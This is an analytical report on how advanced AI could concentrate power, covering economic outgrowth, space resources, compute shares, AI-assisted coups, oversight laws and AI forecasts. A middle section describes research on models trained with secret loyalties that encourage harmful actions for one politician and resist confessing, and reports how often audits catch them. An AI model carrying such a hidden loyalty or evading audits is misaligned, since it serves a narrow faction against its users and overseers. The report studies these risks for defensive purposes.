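| 1 month | 4,096 times | Over 99.9% |

Every row assumes a one-year lead, but that lead gives a larger advantage when industry grows faster. If industry doubled once a year, as Binder calculates a fully automated economy could, the leader would have twice the follower's output, which is a large advantage but well short of control. Davidson's scenario becomes frightening when doubling takes months or weeks. He thinks such fast doubling is plausible near the limits of technology, though he notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

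Even an enormous lead gained through fast growth may not be permanent. Once both countries reached physical limits and growth slowed, the follower would catch up and the leader's share would fall back towards half.

### Trade, copying and force

Countries that trade freely grow together, so the size of a trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow alone, other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a comparable gain would give America about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

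Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines a break that reduces everyone's output to a third, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. But the losses might not be equal. If a leader with 60 per cent of world output lost two-thirds of it and everyone else lost half, the two sides would have equal output. He thinks a leader could avoid most of the cost by separating gradually, or by using the threat of separation to negotiate better terms.

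Copying is a more serious problem, and the one Davidson is least sure about. Rivals can imitate technology that the leader had to discover. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training techniques, and rivals can take apart any robot or chip they manage to buy. Copying shortens the lead. If output doubles every three months, cutting the lead from twelve months to three would reduce the leader's advantage from 16 times to 2.

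Companies would spread the technology even without spies. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would have strong reasons to sell AI services abroad, and many of the first self-replicating factories would probably be built abroad too. A government could ban such sales, but it would lose income and hurt friendly democracies. Davidson thinks an American-led bloc would be the most likely to try this, by extending today's export controls on chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had already seized a government might also try.

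Members of a winning bloc might worry about being left behind next. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

He deliberately leaves out military responses, which could matter more than any of this. North Korea produces well under a thousandth of world output, yet its nuclear weapons make attacking it very dangerous. A country with 94 per cent of world output would still need to disable its rivals' missiles, or stop nearly all of them in flight, before it could safely dictate terms. Rivals that saw their position weakening might impose a blockade or start a war while they still could. But a war against a country that has only grown quickly is hard to justify, and governments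 might hesitate until it was too late.

### Claims in space

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled the rest could stay ahead long after growth on Earth had stopped. Davidson considers two ways countries might divide resources in space. If each took a share in proportion to its output, a leader with 90 per cent of world output would keep its 90 per cent share. If the first to arrive could take almost everything, a country with 60 per cent might end up with more than 90 per cent of the solar system's resources.

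Starting first would not automatically give a country control of all the resources. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for dismantling Mercury, the area of solar collectors doubles about every seven months. A country that started a year before an equally capable rival would have 3.3 times as many collectors, or about 77 per cent of the total, when the material ran out. To get the rest, it would have to keep the rival away from Mercury.

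Growth on Earth might determine who gains lasting control before industry in space can affect the outcome. Industry in space would at first depend on rockets, chips and precision parts from Earth, and a rival able to launch solar collectors could also launch weapons against another country's collectors. A country strong enough to shut such a rival out of the solar system could probably already dominate it on Earth. In that case, industry in space would only help a country that was already dominant stay ahead.

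The law on who owns resources in space is incomplete. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined, forbids countries to appropriate the Moon or other celestial bodies, whether by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. It also makes governments responsible for their companies' activities in space. But it has no rule on who owns material that a company has extracted. A 2015 American law lets US citizens own and sell resources they obtain in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have similar laws. The United States and more than fifty other countries, but not China or Russia, have signed the Artemis Accords, under which extracting resources is not in itself appropriation. The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls the Moon's resources "the common heritage of mankind", but the United States, China and Russia have not joined it.

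National laws on space resources were written with mining in mind. A country that removed half of Mercury could say that it had never claimed the planet and owned only the ore it had extracted. Others could reasonably reply that taking a planet apart amounts to appropriating it, but no court might be able to make the country comply. A state can also leave the Outer Space Treaty with a year's notice. The treaty would restrain countries that needed one another's cooperation, but perhaps not one that already had most of the world's industry.

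### Who has the computing power

Computing power gives an early indication of who might gain such a lead. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) used satellite images and public documents to compare Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It estimated that the Huawei site has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity and will probably remain far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Huawei site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, rising to 141,000 by early 2028.

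Comparing sites suggests a fourteenfold gap, but national shares suggest a sevenfold one and are the better guide, because a country can spread its chips over many sites. The gap could widen. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total at the end of 2025.

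The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in November the American government and AI companies moved to cut Chinese developers off from the smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and outputs of American models they had relied on. He suggests the American lead in AI could grow from 3–6 months to 9 months. At today's rate of economic growth, being nine months ahead in every industry would be worth about 2 per cent of output, but the same lead would matter much more during an intelligence explosion.

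Ownership is also concentrated within the United States. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. But the companies that own the most chips don't necessarily build the best models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's supply at that time, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A company that wanted a monopoly would have to obtain chips from owners with their own ambitions.

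Davidson thinks a single company is unlikely to outgrow the world, but finds the possibility surprisingly plausible. Suppose a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquired $1 trillion of factories and machines, while the rest of the world had $400 trillion. If the company's factories and machines doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion of them after nine months. If they doubled once a year, Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, it would have only $1.7 trillion by then. He later raised his estimate of the chance of success, because a software intelligence explosion might come first and make faster doubling possible. The company would still need its government not to intervene while it built an industrial base larger than any country's.

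### Why coups need cooperation

A small group could avoid this contest by seizing a state that was already ahead. Forethought argues that loyal AI workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access to the best AI would make coups easier. Plotters in past coups have depended heavily on other people.

*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) counts 477 military coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 229 succeeded. Senior officers who belonged to the political elite succeeded in 76 per cent of their attempts, and other officers in 29 per cent. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* also records plots that never became attempts, which make up 281 of its 1,161 events since 1945. Other plots probably went undiscovered.

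In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains these results by comparing coups to coordination games, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others will do. The book draws on a dataset of 471 coup attempts and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Officers caught on the losing side risk prison or death, and few want their soldiers to fire on one another. Most therefore join the side they expect to win, even if they dislike it. Plotters seize broadcasting stations to announce that they have already won, and the announcement may come true if enough officers believe it. Generals can more easily create this impression because they have more authority and contacts.

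*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) describes the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, when the plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side convinced people that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey and called off an attack on the parliament.

A coup's outcome depends on more than expectations about who will win. Orbach points out that Japanese officers turned against a revolt in 1936 after the emperor ordered them to suppress it, because they regarded his authority as divine. In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized a major television station, but President Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* describes a 1967 attempt in Ghana that ended when loyal mid-ranking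 officers arrested the plotters. Whether these people acted from loyalty or from fear of losing, the plotters needed their cooperation and did not get it.

AI could make a coup easier long before it replaced a whole army. Suppose an army has ten equal units, and every commander will join a coup once half the army seems to support it. A plotter who controls one unit has to win over four more commanders, or trick them into believing he has won. If four of the other units consist of robots that obey him, he already has half the army, and the remaining commanders have reason to join. Robots also can't warn the government about the plot unless someone has designed them to.

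AI in late 2026 can do only some of the work of a coup. It can write propaganda, forge a recording of a general pledging support, search messages for signs of disloyalty and help hack military communications. These abilities would help plotters look as if they were winning. But a government could use them too, and officers who expect forgeries may trust only people they know. AI cannot yet replace the soldiers who occupy ministries, guard prisoners and control streets, so for now it would probably help presidents and generals, who already command soldiers, more than outsiders.

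Taking power is also much easier than keeping it. Albrecht and colleagues count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for ten days, and Powell and Thyne, who maintain another widely used list of coups, require only seven. AI that did the work of police and tax collectors could prolong a dictatorship for decades, even if it had played no part in the coup. It might also keep enforcing a dictator's instructions after his death, when regimes often split over who should succeed him.

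### Planting and finding hidden loyalties

Researchers have shown that someone can already give an AI model a secret loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, they trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme harmful actions in favour of one politician under narrow conditions, and to behave normally otherwise. Auditors who could test the models only from outside struggled to tell them from ordinary ones. Knowing whom the model served helped, but detection remained poor, and checking the training data worked better.

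*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing methods on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country. The researchers had trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. With the best extra tool, which used a second AI to generate many varied prompts, it succeeded in 58 per cent. These figures are generous, because the investigator had ten guesses and needed only one to be right. On the models that were hardest to audit, the best tool gave almost no advantage. A more capable investigator might do better, but a company insider might hide a loyalty more carefully than these researchers did.

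A mild example of such favouritism may already exist. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that a publicly deployed frontier model systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a model can give one person's views special weight, but not that anyone intended it to.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that secret loyalties should be easier to find than goals that arise by accident. A plotter would probably have to tell an automated researcher what to do, which would leave a record in the chat logs. Models from different companies are unlikely to share a loyalty, so they could check one another's work. The essay also suggests that the list of plausible beneficiaries is short, with about 25 high-priority names, or between 500 and 2,000 if it includes everybody with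 technical access at the leading companies.

Those advantages are real but limited. If a test for loyalty to a named person gave a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, checking 2,000 names would produce about 20 false alarms per model. Cross-checking fails if one company pulls far ahead of the others, and such a lead is more likely than not, according to the essay. Logs help only if the person under suspicion cannot erase them. Auditors therefore need access to the company's training data and internal records as well as the finished model.

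### The checks that exist in late 2026

A few outsiders now have some of that access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to that of employees, and compared them to bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their work has an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Such evaluators might notice missing logs or an executive's unexplained use of a powerful model, and could warn others, but they couldn't stop a determined company themselves. Their access adds little to anyone's power, although anyone who corrupted METR would weaken a check on two leading companies at once.

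US state laws give more people information about what AI companies are doing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, according to The Paypers. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster. Of these measures, whistleblower protection is probably the most useful against a coup, because it encourages employees to expose a plot. It will be much less useful once AI has replaced most of those employees. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which would not deter anyone trying to take over a country.

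The federal government can act more forcefully, but less openly. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give it access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An analysis in Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The government could use this power to stop a company from deploying a model that the company planned to use against the state. A president could also use it to reward loyal companies, punish others and give his own officials early access to dangerous abilities. The three main proposals in Congress, which Transformer reviewed in December, would create a regulator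 able to block dangerous models. Unless courts and legislators could review the regulator's decisions, a president could abuse its power in the same way.

Military automation could concentrate power most directly. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts and, according to an internal memo, aims for it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A single command could apply the same security checks to every system and make it harder for a supplier to build in a secret loyalty. But it could also put more weapons under one commander's control or expose more of them to the same software flaw. The Science Diplomat reported that governments agreed in Geneva in November to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons but did not decide whether the rules would be binding. Rules for war might not cover a leader who used such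 weapons at home. Domestic law could require several officials who answer to different institutions to approve any domestic use, so that a would-be dictator would still need the consent of people able to refuse.

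## What forecasts and surveys add

Forecasters disagree widely about how soon AI will reach the abilities these scenarios depend on. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Six months earlier, an expert panel's answers about a similar milestone implied a chance of about 20 per cent by 2039. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared older forecasts with what happened. He found that most had underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve, but were right that it would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment.

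### Tripling the pace of AI progress

The survey most relevant to an intelligence explosion is METR's small pilot, *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025). METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", who had excellent records in general forecasting contests. Both groups estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent.

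METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is hard to compare with this, because it covers only one company and well-specified tasks. It also uses a baseline from 2024 and 2025, when progress was already faster than in the pilot's baseline period, so the speed-up relative to the pilot's baseline may be more than twofold. But to meet the pilot's condition, progress must average three times the old pace over two years. If the pace were double at the start of 2027 and rose steadily, it would have to reach four times the old pace by the end of 2028. That would be difficult, though a probability of 8 per cent now looks too low.

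METR also asked superforecasters and experts what they would predict if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5 per cent. Anthropic's pace seems to have doubled before AI could do such projects reliably, so AI's failure at them is weaker evidence against acceleration than the superforecasters' answers suggest.

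### When AI could replace researchers or office workers

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) argues that AI research is mostly patient engineering and that AI is getting very good at it. On one of Anthropic's tests, in which a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model, the average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. AI did less well at improving small models through further training, scoring 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for human teams.

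Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but thinks it could improve itself without them. Most of his evidence comes from tasks with clear scores, where AI does best. His milestone is also easier to reach than an intelligence explosion, because an AI could build its successor without making it better, or finishing it sooner, than people would have.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a much broader milestone, a commercial AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that such AI arrives this century. The median panellist thought that 80 per cent likely. Without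 that assumption, the experts' answers imply chances of roughly 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, which puts an even chance in the late 2050s.

The exact question was when most panellists would agree that such AI exists, which could be later than when it is built. Such questions are easy to misread, and the institute had to revise an earlier report because of an error involving one. On average, the same experts gave AI a 35 per cent chance of mattering at least as much as agriculture by 2040. Many of them apparently think AI could transform society without meeting the strict definition.

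*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults. In the August survey, 91 per cent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 per cent of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, against 5 per cent of American workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do. Part of the gap may reflect their jobs, since AI is better at software than at nursing or building.

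### AI 2027 and its record

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed scenario of the following few years. Clumsy personal assistants and useful coding agents appear in 2025, AI automates much of coding in 2026, and during 2027 AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were later. The table compares some of the scenario's predictions with what happened.

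| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | A lead of 0–2 months |
| China merges its AI projects and gives priority to acquiring compute by mid-2026 | No sign of this by August 2026 |
| The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion |
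| AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 | Probably reached, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right |

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded in February that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By August the estimate was 70 to 90 per cent (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The forecasters graded themselves, and the results depend on which measures are included. Some of the shortfall came from a lower estimate of how much AI was already helping researchers when the scenario began. The scenario did well for such a specific forecast, but its central prediction, a rapid rise to superintelligence in 2027, remains untested.

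The AI Futures Project's forecasters have changed their forecasts several times, and moved their dates later during 2025. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for full coding automation earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). After METR's report in November, they all thought that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress.

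Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4 per cent under even the most aggressive version of their model. They were right to change their minds after such a surprise, but the surprise is also a reason to trust the model less. At the low end of METR's range, the factor would be only about 1.24, and most of the surprise would disappear.

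### Explosive growth, disasters and space

METR's pilot also covered extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. For each event, the experts' median was above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. The gap stayed wide even when METR told both groups to assume that AI progress had tripled. The experts mostly took this to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use, while the superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent that transformation. Binder calculates that energy output would take 4.3 years to double for the first time even with full automation, so the experts' probability of a doubling within a single year looks too high for the near future.

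Anthropic's survey gives a less direct forecast of growth. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the researchers entered each person's answers into an economic model. The median result for American growth in 2030 was 5.4 per cent for the public and 17.1 per cent for staff. Growth of 17.1 per cent a year would double output in about four and a half years, but it is well below the usual 30 per cent threshold for explosive growth. These figures show what people's beliefs imply if the model is right, and few respondents may have realised they were predicting such fast growth.

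For catastrophic misuse, the best forecast is probably *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), also from the Forecasting Research Institute. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. Over ten years, those rates would give chances of about 3 and 14 per cent. The question included accidents, so the chance of deliberate misuse is lower.

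No forecast of similar quality exists for large-scale expansion into space. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how fast it could go but did not estimate the chance that anyone would attempt it by a given date.

### Why the numbers differ

The forecasts disagree partly because they use different milestones. Clark's is AI that can do one company's research, while the panel's is AI that can beat strong professionals in law, accounting and every other office job at a reasonable cost. But Lifland and colleagues' milestone for white-collar work is at least as demanding as the panel's, so their disagreement with the panel is about how fast AI will improve.

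Incentives may also affect forecasts. An AI company benefits when investors expect rapid progress, and Lifland and colleagues use their forecast to argue for a pause. Anthropic has predicted very powerful AI by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considers unlikely. But forecasters with incentives can still be right. Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic: advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Company staff also see new models before anyone else.

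The choice of respondents also affects the results. People who expect AI to have very large effects are more likely to join an AI company or spend their time forecasting AI. METR's eight experts were not a representative sample, and with so few people, one different answer could move the median noticeably. Larger groups do not agree much better. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

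Forecasters also have a poor record on fast-moving AI questions, above all in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent, although he was more optimistic about AI than most. The panel's forecasts also fell behind quickly in 2026. Its experts gave a median forecast that, by the end of the year, AI would be able to complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80 per cent reliability. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

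The errors have gone in both directions. Forecasters in another survey expected a top score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best was 81. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed a large tournament on existential risk and found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that extended current trends, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. This record gives little reason to prefer either group's forecasts of rare disasters. It suggests starting from measured trends when forecasting AI abilities, and being more cautious about predicting sudden social effects.

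### How a detailed story loses probability

A scenario usually becomes less likely with each added detail. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledges this but thinks detailed scenarios are worth writing because they give people specific hypotheses to examine.

Suppose a story has five steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of happening (all the numbers here are invented). If the steps are independent, the chance that all five happen is 0.7 to the fifth power, or 17 per cent. But the steps may share a cause, such as how easy AI research is to automate. Suppose it is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each step has a 90 per cent chance if it is easy and a 50 per cent chance if it is hard. Each step alone still has a 70 per cent chance, but the chance that all five happen rises to 31 per cent. Each row of the table gives the chance that every step up to that point happens.

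| Step | Independent steps | Steps with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do nearly all AI research by the end of 2028 | 70% | 70% |
| AI progress then keeps accelerating | 49% | 53% |
| The acceleration lasts until superintelligence | 34% | 43% |
| One company stays well ahead | 24% | 36% |
| The company avoids a government takeover | 17% | 31% |

The shared cause raises the chance of the whole story because each step that happens is evidence that AI research is easy to automate. Once four have happened, the chance of the fifth is 87 per cent. Earlier steps can also make later ones less likely. A government that had watched the first four might be much more likely to take over the company. If that reduced the chance of the last step to 40 per cent, the whole story would have a 14 per cent chance, lower than if the steps were independent.

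Even then, the chance of superintelligence would still be 43 per cent, because the last two steps only determine who controls it. Similarly, AI 2027's failed prediction about China is much more evidence against its specific story than against an intelligence explosion. A detailed story of slow change would also become less likely if it specified which industries adopted AI, when, and which laws held them back.
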